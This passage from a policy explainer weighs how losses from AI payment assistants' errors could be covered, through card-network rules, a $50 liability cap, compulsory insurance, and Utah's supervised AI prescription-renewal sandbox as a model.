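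According to the Consumer Bankers Association, card networks added their zero-liability policies because they thought people would otherwise be afraid to use cards. The networks have a similar reason to reassure people about assistants, and American Express has announced cover for some assistants' errors.

The association favours private rules that would bind AI developers and merchants as well as banks. The payment processor FIS also wants to build on existing systems. According to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026), the company told a House hearing on 2 December that liability should follow the rules of whichever payment system the assistant used.

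This would be quick to introduce and easy for banks to understand. But Maya's protection would still depend on how her assistant had paid, even if the mistake were the same.

Payment companies have little control over what an assistant decides. A bank could refund its customer, but it could recover the money from the assistant's provider only if the provider had agreed to this as a condition of using the payment network. Otherwise the bank would pay for someone else's error and pass the cost on to all its customers.

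### A cap on users' losses

Congress could instead extend the $50 cap on cardholders' liability for unauthorised credit card charges to cover assistants' errors. The cap would give users a small reason to be careful and leave the rest of any loss to a company that could spread it across many customers.

The UK already does something similar for scams. Since October 2024, its payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A grossly negligent customer can lose the refund, and her bank can deduct up to £100, but neither limit applies to someone whose vulnerability made her easier to deceive. A legislature can therefore protect people who authorised a payment without protecting every kind of carelessness. Scams differ from assistants' errors, though, because a scam involves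 a criminal who lied to the customer.

Defining an error would be the hard part. A cap could reasonably apply when an assistant spends more than its limit, buys the wrong item or ignores a required approval. If it also covered disappointing purchases, it would create the clothes-hire problem. If it covered investment losses, users could gamble $20,000 and lose at most $50.

The cap's wording would also determine whether it helped Maya in Case C. Each of her charges was $40, so a cap of $50 per charge would leave her to bear the whole $1,200 loss. A cap of $50 per error would let her recover $1,150 if the law treated the unwanted insurance as one continuing error.

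Consumer groups have campaigned for a comparable change to the rules on scams, and banks have resisted it. America's Credit Unions' *House Financial Services Committee hearing on payments* describes the trade group's request that Congress fight fraud without shifting liability to financial institutions. The request didn't concern AI assistants, but the group's members would probably also object to paying for the assistants' errors.

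### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could require every provider to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. EU law already requires this of payment initiation services. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The proposal would have covered some purely financial losses, up to €1 million. The European Commission didn't adopt the idea in its 2022 liability proposal.

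Liability insurance pays only when the insured company is legally responsible. Providers' terms exclude liability for most of users' losses, so compulsory insurance alone might still pay Maya nothing. It would help her only if a rule also made the provider liable, or if the policy paid users directly without proof of fault.

Insurers are divided about how much AI risk to accept. Since 2018, the large German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for companies that guarantee their AI's performance. If the error rate exceeds an agreed level, Munich Re funds the compensation. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a technical standard and audits.

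Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion that removes coverage for almost any use of AI from some professional and management liability policies. A small company that puts an assistant into its app might think its ordinary business insurance covers the assistant's errors when it doesn't.

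Insurers' biggest worry is that thousands of customers could lose money at once. A faulty model update could make a million assistants buy the same bad product, whereas car crashes mostly happen separately. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

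### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In a Utah programme, an AI company comes close to accepting responsibility for decisions its software makes alone. The company, Doctronic, has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes the programme as the first in the US to authorise autonomous renewals.

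The AI can renew only medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the programme excludes new diagnoses, higher-risk drugs and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. The AI must refer the patient to a doctor if it detects a worrying symptom or a possible drug interaction. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a renewal costs the patient $4. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can renew drugs in that class on its own. After that, they must review about 10% of renewals, chosen at random.

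The first review is good at finding common errors. If 1% of renewals were wrong, 250 checks would have a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If only 0.1% were wrong, the chance would be 22%. The later checks are therefore needed to find rarer errors.

Doctronic also has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. The company says this holds its software to a standard similar to a doctor's, but the policy doesn't settle who is liable. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said it was unclear whether the company would have the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She said courts hadn't decided, mostly because no one had brought the question to them.

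Utah has some power over the company. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the state's agreements with AI companies can include compensation for users and civil fines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) set a 12-month term for the prescription refill agreement, so the state will soon have to decide whether to continue it.

On 20 April, Utah's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the programme in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The programme was still running on 6 May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should need access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

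Much of this could carry over to money. A regulator could let an assistant renew existing bills and insurance policies on the same terms. People would check the first few hundred renewals of each type and a random sample after that. Maya's $40 add-on would be like a new prescription, so the assistant would have to refer it to her. The debate over health records would also apply to financial records, because an assistant can't judge whether an investment is safe for Maya if it sees only one of her accounts.

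The insurance would be harder to copy. A patient injured by a bad prescription has suffered physical harm, which negligence law readily compensates, while Maya has lost only money. Doctors also have clinical guidelines for judging whether a renewal was right, but no similar guidelines exist for choosing the best rucksack. Cost could be a problem too, because refunds in the invented flight example came to $4.50 per booking, more than Doctronic's entire fee.

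### Where banks, consumer groups and Congress stand

The Consumer Bankers Association said in January that immediate changes to the law were unlikely and might be unnecessary. But participants at its symposium suggested several reforms, including a ban on payments from merchants to AI providers for steering purchases, modelled on US rules against kickbacks in property sales. They also discussed state licences for AI providers, with bonds to cover consumers' losses. The equivalent licences for money transfer companies can take two years and cost more than $1 million to obtain across 49 states, and similar requirements for AI providers would favour large ones.

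The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has been less definite. At a House hearing in June, Representative Bill Foster asked what happens when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. According to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), the institute's witness agreed that regulators and Congress should consider the question, and also asked to whom advisers owe their fiduciary duties.

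Consumer groups want to keep existing protections and add to them. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* includes a duty of loyalty and a "duty of vigor", which requires financial products to actively help customers use their legal rights. An assistant that met this standard would have told Maya about the deadline for disputing her insurance charges. The standard is voluntary. In a Consumer Reports survey, 57% of Americans thought current law didn't adequately protect them from the risks of AI in finance.

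The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, asked Congress in August to reject regulatory sandboxes for AI in finance. These programmes, such as Utah's, relax some rules while a company tests a product. The group argues that such exemptions shift the cost of misconduct from companies to the people it hurts. Its objection would be weaker if a sandbox required the company to compensate users, because they would then have more protection than under ordinary contracts.

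Warner's bill is still before the Senate Commerce Committee. In the House, a bipartisan group has proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. PYMNTS's *Congress Pushes AI Agents Into the Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the US standards agency, NIST, would have to develop standards for recording each agent's maker, its actions and what it gains access to. These records would give a user like Maya evidence that is now held mostly by the provider, though they wouldn't determine who pays.
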